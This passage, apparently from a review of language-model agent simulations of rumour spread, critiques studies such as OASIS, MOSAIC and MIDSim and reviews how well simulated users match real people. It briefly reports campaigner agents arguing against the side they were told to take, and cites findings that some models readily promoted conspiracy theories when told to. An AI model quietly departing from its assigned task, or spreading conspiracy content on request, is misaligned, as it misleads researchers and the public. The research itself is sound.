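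This design records belief and sharing separately, unlike most contagion models. But the prompt partly links them again by requiring the marks to be consistent with the post. Imran, who reshared the Tarnley warning although he thought it was nonsense, would have broken the instructions.

### Four rumours in four networks

Hu and colleagues tested four rumours: that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu is not dead, that someone has found a living dinosaur in Yellowstone National Park, that real people are secretly operating large language models, and that three ales a day can heal cancer. They ran each experiment for 500 turns. Three of their networks were artificial, and the fourth came from real Facebook friendships. In the table, clustering is the average chance that two of an agent's friends are friends with each other. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures, assuming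 every agent gets the same number of turns.

| Network | Agents | Friends per agent | Clustering | Turns per agent | Posts received from friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 5 | 40 |
| Scale-free (a few hubs) | 100 | 7.8 | 0.16 | 5 | 39 |
| Small-world | 100 | 4.0 | 0.21 | 5 | 20 |
| Facebook | 168 | 19.7 | 0.53 | 3 | 59 |

Rumours spread furthest in the small-world network, where up to half of the agents accepted the most successful one. They spread less in the random and scale-free networks, and least in the Facebook network. Some agents accepted a rumour and later rejected it after reading more posts.

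Two further experiments used only the scale-free network. All four rumours spread widely when they started with the agents who had the most friends and those agents also posted most often, but none got far when the program chose both the starting agents and the posters at random. Across all the experiments, the results ranged from no spread to 83% of agents. No rumour got past about 50% in the comparison of networks, so the 83% must come from the later experiments, on a network that had seemed fairly resistant. Who starts a rumour, who posts most and how gullible the agents are can evidently matter more than the choice of network.

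### How much of the result comes from the design?

Hu and colleagues suggest that the Facebook network resisted rumours because its agents saw posts from many sources, and because agents in a cluster tended to share beliefs and reject a rumour together. The second explanation doesn't fit the other networks, because rumours spread most in the small-world network, which was more clustered than the random and scale-free ones.

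The number of friends fits the results better, since rumours spread less when agents had more friends. In most contagion models the opposite happens, because an extra tie gives the rumour another chance to spread. Here, an extra friend also adds posts that ignore or criticise the rumour. By the end of a run, an agent in the small-world network would have received about 20 posts from friends, compared with 59 in the Facebook network, so one post about a dinosaur would stand out more. Real feeds may work similarly. But the small-world network differed from the others in density, clustering and the typical distance between agents all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. A small-world network with 400 ties instead of 200 would have been a better comparison.

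The runs were also short. An agent had five turns on average in the artificial networks and three in the Facebook network, where about one agent in 20 would never have had a turn if the program chose agents at random. Some rumours may still have been spreading when the run ended. The number of believers in the dinosaur rose almost in a straight line, whereas a contagion usually starts slowly and speeds up. The steady rise may be partly an artefact of the simulation, because only one agent can change its beliefs in each turn.

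The researchers also wrote the agents' gullibility into the prompts. Each persona has a score from 1 to 4 for accepting rumours and from 1 to 3 for passing them on. An agent with an acceptance score of 4 "will easily accept any rumors, even if there are doubts or criticisms". An agent with a score of 2 accepts rumours once they appear often or seem to make sense, which is close to a threshold model written in words. When Hu and colleagues lowered the agents' receptiveness, rumours spread less. This is a useful check that the model follows its instructions, but it adds nothing new to what is known about how personality affects rumours.

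Every prompt contains the full list of rumours, so an agent that has never received a post about the dinosaur still has to mark that rumour true or false. Some recorded beliefs might come from the list rather than from other agents, just as some residents of Tarnley might first hear of poison in the reservoir from a survey. The prompt includes an instruction not to let the list affect the model's judgement of the posts. A run in which no agent started with a rumour would have shown how well this instruction works.

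Finally, GPT-4o-mini's training data covered some of these claims. Hu and colleagues think this is why most agents rejected the rumours about history and engineering, and that the dinosaur and ale rumours did better because the model had less information about nature and health. Four rumours are too few to establish this, and the training data, drawn from much of the internet, presumably included the fact that dinosaurs are extinct. Reports of new discoveries may instead be harder to rule out because the discoveries could have been made after training ended. Either way, agents' responses to a falsehood covered in their training data are a poor guide to how people would respond to a new one. An invented claim about a fictional town would be a fairer test.

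The researchers had also planned to test ways of slowing the rumours, but they left that to future work.

### A recommender and a million agents

Hu and colleagues' agents receive everything their friends post, as on an early social network. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, added a recommendation system, so that agents also see posts from accounts they don't follow. In their version of X, posts from followed accounts are ranked by likes. Each post from a stranger gets a score:

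$$\text{score}=R\times F\times S,\qquad F=\max\bigl(1,\ \log_{1000}(\text{followers}+1)\bigr)$$

*R* is higher for newer posts, and *S* measures how closely the post matches the user's profile and recent activity. *F* is 1 for an author with up to about 1,000 followers and 2 for one with a million. A post by an author with a million followers therefore scores the same as an equally recent post with twice the *S* by an author with 1,000.

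OASIS agents can choose from up to 21 actions, including following, muting, searching and doing nothing. Each agent's memory stores the posts it has encountered, its earlier actions and the reasons it gave for them. Each agent also has a set probability of being active in each hour of the day. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta.

Yang and colleagues compared OASIS with 198 real Twitter cascades of 100 to 700 users. They gave the agents real profiles, follower links and earlier posts, started each cascade with the original tweet, and compared the first 150 minutes. The typical gap between the simulated and real curves was about 30% of the real final value. For a cascade that reached 300 accounts in that time, this would be an error of about 90 accounts. Size and maximum breadth were about right on average, but the simulated chains of reshares were too short.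 The researchers blame their simple recommender and the limited data on users.

The test was easier than it sounds because the researchers drew the users from the records of the cascades. The agents represented people known to have reshared the post, so the simulation didn't have to predict which other Twitter users would ignore it. The comparison of depth also relies on knowing the real chains of reshares, which Twitter's records don't include.

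When the researchers removed the recommender, most cascades ended early, typically after a broadcast from one very popular account. The exceptions were cascades on some entertainment topics, where fans already followed one another closely. A model that uses only follower links could therefore miss much of the spread on a platform that recommends posts.

For their largest experiment, Yang and colleagues created a million agents and connected them to 196 more based on real, popular users. They wrote four pairs of news items, each with one true and one false item, and had the same popular account post both. In every pair, the false item led to more related posts than the true one. The researchers describe misinformation as more influential than official news, but this conclusion has several problems.

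The false items made more dramatic claims. For example, one true item reported that a superhero film had broken box-office records, while its false counterpart announced the end of the series. All four false items also ended with hashtags, and none of the true ones did. With only four pairs, the study can't separate the effect of falsehood from the effects of drama and hashtags. The researchers counted a post as related if it shared enough distinctive words with the news item, so a rebuttal would have counted towards the false item's influence.

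The number of agents is also a little misleading. Each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active at each of the 60 steps, and therefore a 55% chance of never being active, so more than half of the million would have done nothing.

### A simulation with the opposite result

*MOSAIC* starts with 50 agents and adds up to two more at each of 40 steps. Its feed, which is much simpler than that of OASIS, puts newer posts first and reserves some places for followed accounts. Its agents have more elaborate memories than those in OASIS, and the program retrieves relevant memories before an agent acts. The news consisted of real articles, 10% of which the rating company NewsGuard considered false. The researchers ran the simulation with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

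False news spread no further than true news in these runs, but that result rests on very few shares. Without any fact-checking, the three models together made 153 shares of 1,206 true posts and four shares of 134 false posts. That is about 0.13 shares per true post and 0.03 per false one, a fourfold gap, but a few more shares of false posts would have closed most of it. How little the agents shared overall is more striking than the difference between true and false posts. The paper suggests that companies' safety training makes the models reluctant to pass on doubtful content.

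The two simulations used different language models, feeds and methods of choosing news, so it is unclear which difference produced their opposite results. *MOSAIC* also compared its agents with 204 people whose survey answers had supplied the agents' personas. Average numbers of likes and comments didn't differ significantly between the groups, although people shared slightly more. Similar averages may not mean that agents behave like people.

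### Simulating a real event on three platforms

*MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, June 2026) models in more detail how a post reaches someone. Its agents can see a post in the feed of accounts they follow, in a notification, among recommended posts, or by searching for it. If an agent doesn't have enough information to decide how to respond, the program has it write a search query and adds the results to what the agent can see.

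The researchers tested the system on online discussion, beginning in November 2025, of a leak involving peer reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They collected posts and responses from 130 users on Weibo, 1,476 on the Chinese platform RedNote and 1,067 on Twitter. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B as the language model, the simulated number of responses differed from the actual number by an average of 4.7% on Weibo, 3.7% on RedNote and 2.4% on Twitter. A standard independent-cascade model was wrong by 82% on RedNote and 62% on Twitter, although one threshold-based model was wrong by 22% on Twitter.

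That is a large improvement, but the comparison favours MIDSim. The older models could spread the news only through follower links, and their spreading rates came from a standard formula instead of from the data. MIDSim's settings differed between platforms. An active agent was certain to receive posts from its follow feed on Weibo and RedNote, but had only a 5.5% chance on Twitter. Liu and colleagues presumably chose such a specific number because it fitted the Twitter data. All three tests also concerned the same event, so they don't show whether the settings would work for other events.

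Comparing the ways agents see a post is more informative, because the agents stay the same. On Weibo, follow feeds and notifications alone gave better results than recommendations and search alone, but the reverse was true on RedNote and Twitter. Using both was best on all three platforms. These results fit the evidence that users of some platforms get much of their content from strangers.

In one RedNote example, the simulated comments were mostly supportive or neutral and left out some opposing views that appeared in the real discussion. A simulation can therefore match the number of responses but misrepresent what people said. That would matter a great deal for a rumour, because the replies may contain the first good evidence against it.

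### Mixing language models with simple rules

Running a language model for every user is expensive, so some researchers reserve it for the users who matter most. Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) introduced a hybrid simulation called HiSim in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*. They collected tweets about three subjects, including the #MeToo movement, and simulated 1,000 users for each event they studied. A language model wrote the posts of 300 influential or very active users. Each of the other 700 was represented only by an attitude, a number between −1 and 1 that a formula updated in response to other users' attitudes.

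The formula that simulates ordinary users can't process text, so another language model classifies each core user's post by the side it takes, and a separate program estimates how strongly the post is worded. The simulation combines these two results into a number that the ordinary users can respond to. Mou and colleagues left out ordinary users' influence on core users because they considered it too slight.

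That simplification is reasonable for a campaign led by celebrities, but it could be badly wrong for a rumour. In Tarnley, Lucy, the radio presenter, saw the warning because Imran, an ordinary user, had reshared it. If HiSim treated Lucy as a core user and Dana and Imran as ordinary ones, the warning could not have reached her, and the simulation would have left out the step that gave the rumour most of its audience.

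*IntervenSim* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, April 2026) reduces computation in a different way, by having each agent represent a group of people with similar interests and backgrounds. Simulating an event takes about ten such agents on average. A few "source agents" represent governments, news media and opinion leaders. At each step, a source agent can do nothing or choose one of five measures: restricting the spread of the story, refuting it, publicising it, responding to the public, or making a formal announcement. When a group has a discussion or an official measure to react to, a language model works out how its attitude changes. Otherwise, a formula replaces the group's attitude with the average of other groups' attitudes.

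The researchers compared the simulation with seven days of real traffic for events on X, Reddit and Weibo. The table shows the average error in predicted engagement, as a percentage of actual engagement.

| Simulation | Agents per event | Error |
|---|---|---|
| S³ (individual users) | 1,000 | 68.7% |
| GA-S³ (groups) | 16 | 16.5% |
| IntervenSim without source agents' measures | 6 | 14.7% |
| IntervenSim | 10 | 9.6% |

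Adding more agents doesn't guarantee a better prediction. But a simulation of ten groups has no cascade, so it can't show who passed the rumour to whom or how long the chains were. It is best suited to predicting how much attention an event will get.

Zhang and colleagues also reran some events with an official measure removed or moved to another day, and the simulated traffic changed. These results cannot be checked against real data, because each event happened only once. If a simulation accurately predicts the real traffic, that is some reason to trust its reruns, but two simulations could fit the real traffic equally well and still give different results when an announcement is removed.

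### When opinions move without a campaign

Many of these experiments introduce a rumour or a correction and then measure how far the agents' opinions move. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (November 2026), Nasim and Fay show that this measure can be seriously misleading, because the agents' opinions also move when nobody is campaigning.

Each simulated population has 30 agents, and each agent reads the opinions of four others. In every round, each agent rewrites its own opinion as a short text. Two further agents, running on Claude Sonnet 5, compete to influence the population. The "proponent" argues that a claim is true and the "challenger" argues that it is false, and each can send up to 250 messages over 25 rounds. Eight rounds without messages follow, to show whether the effects last. A separate model later scores every opinion from −1 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance),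 and none of the agents see the scores.

The researchers had to assign the agents' starting attitudes because, in a trial run where the agents generated their own, every response was noncommittal and every opinion scored exactly zero.

They tested eight claims and also ran each one with no campaign at all, using the same networks, personas and starting attitudes. In those runs, the average opinion drifted by −0.15 for the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and by +0.15 for the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths. Agents generally moved towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. To measure a campaign's effect at round *t*, Nasim and Fay therefore subtract the average opinion in the run without a campaign from the average in the run with one:

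$$A^{t}=\bar{x}^{t}-\bar{x}^{t}_{\text{no campaign}}$$

Suppose average opinion falls from −0.20 to −0.50 during a correction campaign, but also falls to −0.35 in the matching run without a campaign. The campaign then accounts for only half of the 0.30 fall, and the other half is drift that would have happened anyway. In the actual MMR runs with both campaigners, drift accounted for about two-fifths of the change.

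Opinions also became more alike. Without any campaign, their variance, a measure of their spread, fell by 29% to 45% on all eight claims. The fall was unrelated to the size or direction of the drift, so a population can lose much of its disagreement while its average opinion hardly moves. A researcher who saw only the runs with a campaign might easily credit the campaign with creating a consensus.

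#### Campaigners that argue for the other side

The campaigners often did not follow their instructions. On the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, 97% of the proponent's messages argued that it does not, so both sides were correcting the claim. On the claim that vaccination has reduced child deaths, 58% of the challenger's messages supported the claim. Both sides mostly argued as instructed on the three contested claims and on genetically modified food.

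This behaviour is welcome in a public chatbot but ruins an experiment on false rumours unless someone reads the messages. It also depends on the model and the instructions. Costello and colleagues found that some models readily promoted conspiracy theories when told to. People could write the false messages instead, but the agents might still make them more accurate when paraphrasing them.

#### Does it pay to speak last?

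Nasim and Fay also varied when each side sent its messages. They used a contested claim about economic growth and carbon emissions, which both campaigners argued mostly as instructed. Each side could use its message budget early, late or evenly throughout. The proponent did best when the two sides campaigned at different times. It gained 0.15 when it went early and the challenger went late, but only 0.03 when both went late. The challenger generally did best by matching the proponent's timing. For every pair of schedules, at least one side could have done better by switching.

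The researchers then sent the same number of messages to the same places at the same times in a population of simple numerical agents. With these agents, both sides did best by campaigning late, because each message shifted opinion by a fixed amount and the last shift had the least time to fade. The language-model agents didn't respond this way, perhaps because they reinterpret each argument in light of what they have already read.

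Most combinations of schedules had only eight runs, and the overall advantage of avoiding the other side's schedule was barely distinguishable from zero. The result still illustrates how a conclusion can depend on whether the agents read arguments or add up numbers. It applies to populations of agents, and Nasim and Fay explicitly don't claim that people would behave the same way.

### What does a run cost?

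*Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) explains that a full simulation needs one call to the language model for every combination of user and post, so a million users and 100 posts would need 100 million calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off among computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour. OASIS reduces computation partly by leaving most agents inactive at any moment.

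| Simulation | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 100 to 168 agents | 500 model calls per run |
| IntervenSim | about 10 group agents | 8 minutes per event |
| OASIS, small run | 300 agents, 30 steps | 26 minutes on one A100 chip |
| OASIS, largest run | 1 million agents, 60 steps | up to a week on 24 A100 chips |
| *MOSAIC* | all experiments | about $940 in fees to AI companies |
| Nasim and Fay | 992 runs of 30 agents | about a million written opinions |

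The A100 is an Nvidia chip for running AI models. A week on 24 of them is about 4,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $8,000 at a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour.

One run is seldom enough, because the program chooses agents at random and small differences can grow. Yang and colleagues repeated two of their Twitter cascades ten times each. The cascade with no other posts in circulation gave fairly similar results every time. When 33 other posts were competing for attention, only six of the ten runs stayed close together. Twenty repeats of the million-agent run would cost about $160,000 at the same price, and testing a single change would take another twenty. The classic rumour model doesn't need repeated runs, because its equations can be solved on paper.

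### Questions that contagion models cannot pose

Language-model agents are worth the extra resources only if the question depends on what the posts say. In Tarnley, the water company could publish its laboratory results with an explanation of the iron deposits, or just announce that the water is safe. A contagion model can compare these two corrections only if the modeller already knows how infectious each one is. With language-model agents, the researcher can write both messages and let the agents respond to the wording.

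Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, describe a simulation designed for comparisons of this kind. They write behaviour as

$$B=f(P,E)$$

where *P* is the population, *E* is everything the agents encounter, and *f* is the rule or language model that turns these into behaviour *B*. The researcher can pause a run, make a copy, change *E* in the copy and let both continue. For Tarnley, the two runs would be identical until half past three, when one population would receive the explanation and the other the bare announcement.

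Researchers could use the same method to study whether a rumour gains or loses detail as people retell it, whether a correction from a neighbour works better than one from the company, or whether an argument that persuades believers of one rumour makes them doubt another. A contagion model can't simulate these effects because it doesn't include the text of messages.

Researchers can also ask agents to explain their actions, but the explanations are hard to use because they are also generated text and may have little connection with what caused the actions. In a *MOSAIC* experiment with 161 agents, the sentiment of an agent's explanation matched the sentiment of the post it was reacting to only 21% of the time. Neither the agents' demographic traits nor the subjects of the posts reliably predicted which users or posts became popular. The researchers suspect that the feed mattered more, since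 following an account made its posts more visible and so brought it more attention.

Contagion models remain better for finding thresholds, which requires running the same rumour thousands of times with slightly different settings. Feng, Hitz and colleagues combined them with language models by giving simple agents the adoption thresholds they had measured in the language models. This let them run a great many variants, but the simple agents could not read what anyone had written.

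## Validity: do simulated users behave like people?

A simulated correction may win over every agent in the population, but this matters to a platform only if real users would respond in a similar way. Researchers find out through validation, which means checking a simulation against data about real people that they did not use to build it. A simulation can pass at four levels, in rising order of difficulty:

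1. Plausible output. The posts read as if people had written them, and the course of the rumour makes sense.
2. Matching averages. If 3% of real users share a post, about 3% of the agents do too.
3. Matching relations between variables. If people who distrust doctors are slightly more likely to believe a vaccine rumour, so are agents who distrust doctors, and by about as much.
4. Predicting the effect of a change. If a warning label reduces real sharing by a tenth, it reduces simulated sharing by a tenth.

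A platform deciding whether to label false posts needs a simulation that predicts how labels would change sharing. Suppose 10% of the people who see a rumour share it, and a label would lower this to 9%. A simulation could match the 10% and still predict a fall to 5%, and no data from before the label would reveal the error. If the platform only wants to know which of two labels works better, the simulation needs to rank their effects correctly but can get the sizes wrong.

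### How researchers check their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact in order to reproduce human social behaviour. The studies used five kinds of check: judgements by people or by other language models, comparison with well-known social patterns, comparison with earlier simulations, comparison with human data, and tests of whether the simulation is consistent with itself. Fifteen of the 35 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people whether a conversation seemed believable, and 22 used them as the main evidence. Most studies reported a single run. (One person classified all the studies, so another reader might have counted slightly differently.)

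Seeming believable to human readers is weak evidence that simulated users behave like people, because people are poor at telling AI-written text from human text. Software detects clear differences between the two, with language models writing longer and more polite posts. Some researchers ask a language model to judge the agents' realism, but this is not a very independent check because the agents are also run by language models.

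A simulation that reproduces a well-known pattern may not show that its agents behave like people, because language models learn from scientific papers as well as from ordinary conversation. If false news spreads faster than true news in a simulation, the agents may be behaving like people, or the model may be repeating the result of the famous 2018 study of Twitter from its training data.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that the way a simulation is validated should fit its purpose. For example, a simulation of how ranking affects sharing needs to match real sharing, but gains little from a realistic writing style. Roughly half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside data, but few of these comparisons tested the mechanism the simulation was supposed to explain.

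### Do agents react as often as people?

Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, asked 1,511 people in Serbia how they would react to 56 social media posts. They then gave 27 language models descriptions of the same people and asked for each person's reactions. People and agents could choose more than one reaction, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

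| Reaction | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 17.0% |
| Like | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| Dislike | 19.7% | 35.5% |
| Comment | 6.8% | 11.8% |
| Share | 2.8% | 3.8% |

The agents shared 38% more often than people said they would, which could change whether a simulated rumour dies out. Suppose that on a real platform every 100 shares of a rumour lead to 75 more, so the rumour dies out. If agents shared 38% more often and nothing else differed, every 100 shares would lead to about 103 more, and the simulated rumour could keep growing until it ran out of new people.

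Predicting what a particular person will do is harder. In a second test, which offered only "like" and "dislike", GPT-5.2 was right 67.0% of the time, while always answering "like" would have been right 69.7% of the time. The agents' answers still contained some information about individuals. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2 scored about 0.29. A simple program based on the words in the posts and personas scored 0.36, though it had been trained on some of the same people's reactions.

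Newer models were not consistently better. Across all five reactions, Grok 3 Mini ranked first of the 27 models and the newer Grok 4.1 Fast ranked second to last. But Grok 3 Mini did much worse than GPT-5.2 when choosing between "like" and "dislike", so a model that suits one task may be a poor choice for a very similar one.

### Belief and sharing in three surveys

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) tested relations between variables using surveys about false claims on health, climate change and pandemic politics. One health claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. Participants said whether they believed each claim and whether they would share it.

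The researchers gave language models, including GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, a profile of each participant. Each profile covered demographics, attitudes and habits (such as trust in science and use of social media), and the participant's personal network (such as how many people they discussed important matters with and whether those people knew one another). The researchers asked about belief and sharing in separate prompts so that the model could not repeat its previous answer.

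The simulated answers had roughly the right averages in many cases and correlated modestly with the real participants' answers. The relations between variables were much less accurate. In the table, "variance explained" is the share of the differences between people's answers that a formula based on their profiles can predict.

| | Health, US | Climate, US | Politics, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
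| Participants | 486 | 377 | 708 |
| Correlation of belief and sharing: people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of belief and sharing: simulation | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variance in belief explained: people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variance in belief explained: simulation | 83% | 76% | 74% |
| Variance in sharing explained: people | 19% | 21% | 4% |
| Variance in sharing explained: simulation | 86% | 75% | 58% |

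The researchers tried two other ways of presenting the profiles. Across all three versions, the simulated correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 and the variance explained from 58% to 87%. They also removed each type of information from the formula to see how much worse its predictions became. Both attitudes and personal networks mattered for real people, but for simulated people attitudes dominated and removing the network information made almost no difference.

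Part of the gap comes from the method. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers from 13 model set-ups before calculating these figures, and averaging removes noise. Suppose the profile accounts for half the variance in one set-up's answers and the rest is independent noise. After averaging 13 such answers, the profile accounts for

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5/13}\approx0.93$$

or 93% of the variance. A single agent would therefore probably be less predictable than the table suggests.

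Averaging can't explain everything, though. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) analysed each model's answers separately and found a similar distortion. The correlation between belief in climate change and effort in a task that earned money for planting trees was only 0.11 in the human data, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. Averaging also doesn't explain why personal networks counted for so little compared with attitudes.

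### What these errors would do to a rumour

If a simulation assumes that everyone who shares a rumour believes it, corrections will look far more effective than they are. Suppose 1,000 people see the Tarnley warning and 300 believe it. A fifth of the believers share it. A tenth of the others also share it, to ask about it, to joke about it or, like Imran, just in case. That makes 60 + 70 = 130 shares. A correction that halves the number of believers reduces the total to 30 + 85 = 115, a fall of 12%. In a simulation where all 130 sharers are believers, the same correction would halve sharing to 65.

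Overly predictable agents would make it look easy to target warnings at the right users. A simulated platform could identify most future sharers from their profiles and warn only them. In the three surveys, profiles explained at most about a fifth of the variance in real people's sharing, so a real platform would miss many sharers and warn many people who had no intention of sharing. Predictable agents might also confine a rumour to one part of the network. Friends tend to resemble one another, so a rumour could spread through a group of like-minded agents and stop at its edge, where in real life an unlikely sharer might have passed it on to another group.

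An agent that ignored its personal network would respond much the same whether it was surrounded by sceptics or believers. Measures that work through friends, such as encouraging people to correct one another, might then seem useless. However, the surveys described each person's network in a few lines of a profile, while agents in a full simulation receive their friends' posts. The experiments on energy policy and messaging apps showed that language models respond to what others have done when the prompt includes it. Agents in a full simulation might therefore give their friends too much weight instead of too little.

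### The best case for simulated people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers can overcome five main problems: answers that are too uniform, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, a tendency to please the user, answers that look human but come from very unhuman processes, and failure in unfamiliar situations.

A simple game shows the lack of variety in language models' answers. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that number, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. People choose a wide range of numbers, with a median of 17, while language models almost always choose 19 or 20. Anthis and colleagues suggest several remedies, including describing each person in more detail and asking the model to predict how a group will answer instead of playing one of its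 members. They consider simulations good enough for pilot studies and exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm, but not yet good enough to replace research on people in general.

The case for simulated users has become stronger. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate people's responses under each condition, and calculated the effects from the differences between conditions. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They remained accurate for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't just have memorised the answers.

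This evidence is at the hardest of the four levels, where newer models have also improved most clearly. Anthis and colleagues report correlations, adjusted for measurement error, from an earlier version of the study. These were −0.09 and 0.25 for two versions of GPT-3, 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, compared with 0.84 for members of the public. They also note that the study has no separate results for the effects that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

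GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A correlation doesn't reveal this kind of error. If three labels actually reduce sharing by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a simulation predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is 1. The simulation could be used to choose the best label, but a platform that relied on its figures would expect three times the actual benefit.

Interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, are harder to predict than main effects. For example, a label might work on people who trust the fact-checker but backfire on those who don't. *The AI interviewer* describes a project that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

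In most of these experiments, people also respond alone to something a researcher shows them. On a social network, one person's decision to share determines what others see, so predicting how far a rumour will spread takes more than accurately predicting individual responses.

### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Li and Ji tested whether simulations that match people's answers well also predict effects well. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or none. Three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated every participant. The researchers compared the results with those of two standard statistical formulas fitted to the human data.

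On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' answers were off by about 25 points per person on average, compared with 23 to 24 for the formulas. The models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the formulas. The formulas' better performance isn't surprising, since they were fitted to real responses, but comparing individual answers alone would have made the two methods look about equally good. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

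Choosing a prompt because it produced realistic answers could make the estimated effects less accurate. When the researchers included real answers from six similar people in each prompt, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

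Another prompt told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour. This reduced the errors in estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations, but in GPT-4o-mini it raised the correlation between belief and tree planting to 0.75, even further from the human figure of 0.11. A simulation can therefore get better at predicting effects while getting worse at matching the correlations found in people, so researchers have to test both.

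Li and Ji's results are less encouraging than those of Ashokkumar and colleagues, but the two studies are compatible. Ashokkumar and colleagues mainly tested whether predicted effects correlated with real ones, while Li and Ji measured how far off each prediction was. Li and Ji also used small models and covered many countries. Their largest errors were for tree planting, which takes more effort than ticking a box in a survey. Resharing takes only one tap, so it may be easier to simulate than tree planting, but it is still a behaviour rather than an opinion.

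### Training agents on human data

Most simulations use a commercial chatbot with a short description of a person. Giving the model much more information can improve on this. Anthis and colleagues describe a project that interviewed 1,052 Americans and put the transcripts into the prompts. The agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone gave the same answer 80% of the time, the agent would be right about 68% of the time. But extra detail doesn't always help much. In the Serbian study, adding attitudes and habits to basic demographic details raised accuracy across the five reactions only from 69.6% to 71.5%.

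Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than it had before fine-tuning, and 13% better than GPT-4o. When the training data included some conditions of a study, fine-tuning improved predictions for the remaining conditions by 71%. A platform might therefore get the best results by testing a few labels on real users, then simulating how users would respond to variations of those labels.

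*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a similar model, Centaur, which outperformed specialised psychological models at predicting the choices of people whose data it had not seen. But predicting how new people will behave in a familiar experiment is easier than predicting behaviour in a new situation. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) shows that methods which predict behaviour from a text description of the task can fail badly under new experimental conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship. Standard validation does not detect this, because it usually tests the method on more data of the same kind. Simulating a measure that no platform has tried also means predicting behaviour under new conditions.

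*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) builds profiles from what people did in earlier experiments and selects the details that improve the simulation. It then tests the profiles on new people in experiments with a new design.

### The same persona in different words

An agent's behaviour can depend on how the researcher words its persona. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when given a plain description of a persona, but only 23.0% of the time when given a more descriptive version of the same persona.

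When GPT-5.2 played against simple programs with fixed strategies, the same rewording changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points. The difference was larger when two agents played each other and each responded to the other's choices. Interaction also made the difference larger for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The researchers also simulated a social network of 100 agents, writing the personas either as bullet points or as prose. They measured how strongly agents tended to interact with others who shared their opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the format shifted this measure by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 but by only 0.002 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku had been the most sensitive model in the prisoner's dilemma, where different wordings changed its cooperation by up to 77.7 points, so a model that is stable in one simulation may be very unstable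 in another.

Newer models have evidently not solved this problem. Researchers can at least measure it by repeating a simulation with different wordings and models, though *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) warns that the cost can become prohibitive. Results that stay the same across these runs may still be wrong. When Choi and colleagues changed the order of the information in their profiles, the link between belief and sharing stayed about as exaggerated as before.

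### Memorised experiments and refusals

A language model may recognise the experiment it is in. In Solomon Asch's study of conformity, people had to say which of several lines matched another in length, after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave language models a text version. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but followed it 83.3% of the time when the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment. That rate fell to 39.2% when invented symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case.

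Bose notes that naming the experiment may hint at how to behave, even if the model hasn't memorised the results. Either way, the majority's answer alone did not make the model conform. Telling agents in the prompt that they are taking part in a study of misinformation could affect their behaviour similarly.

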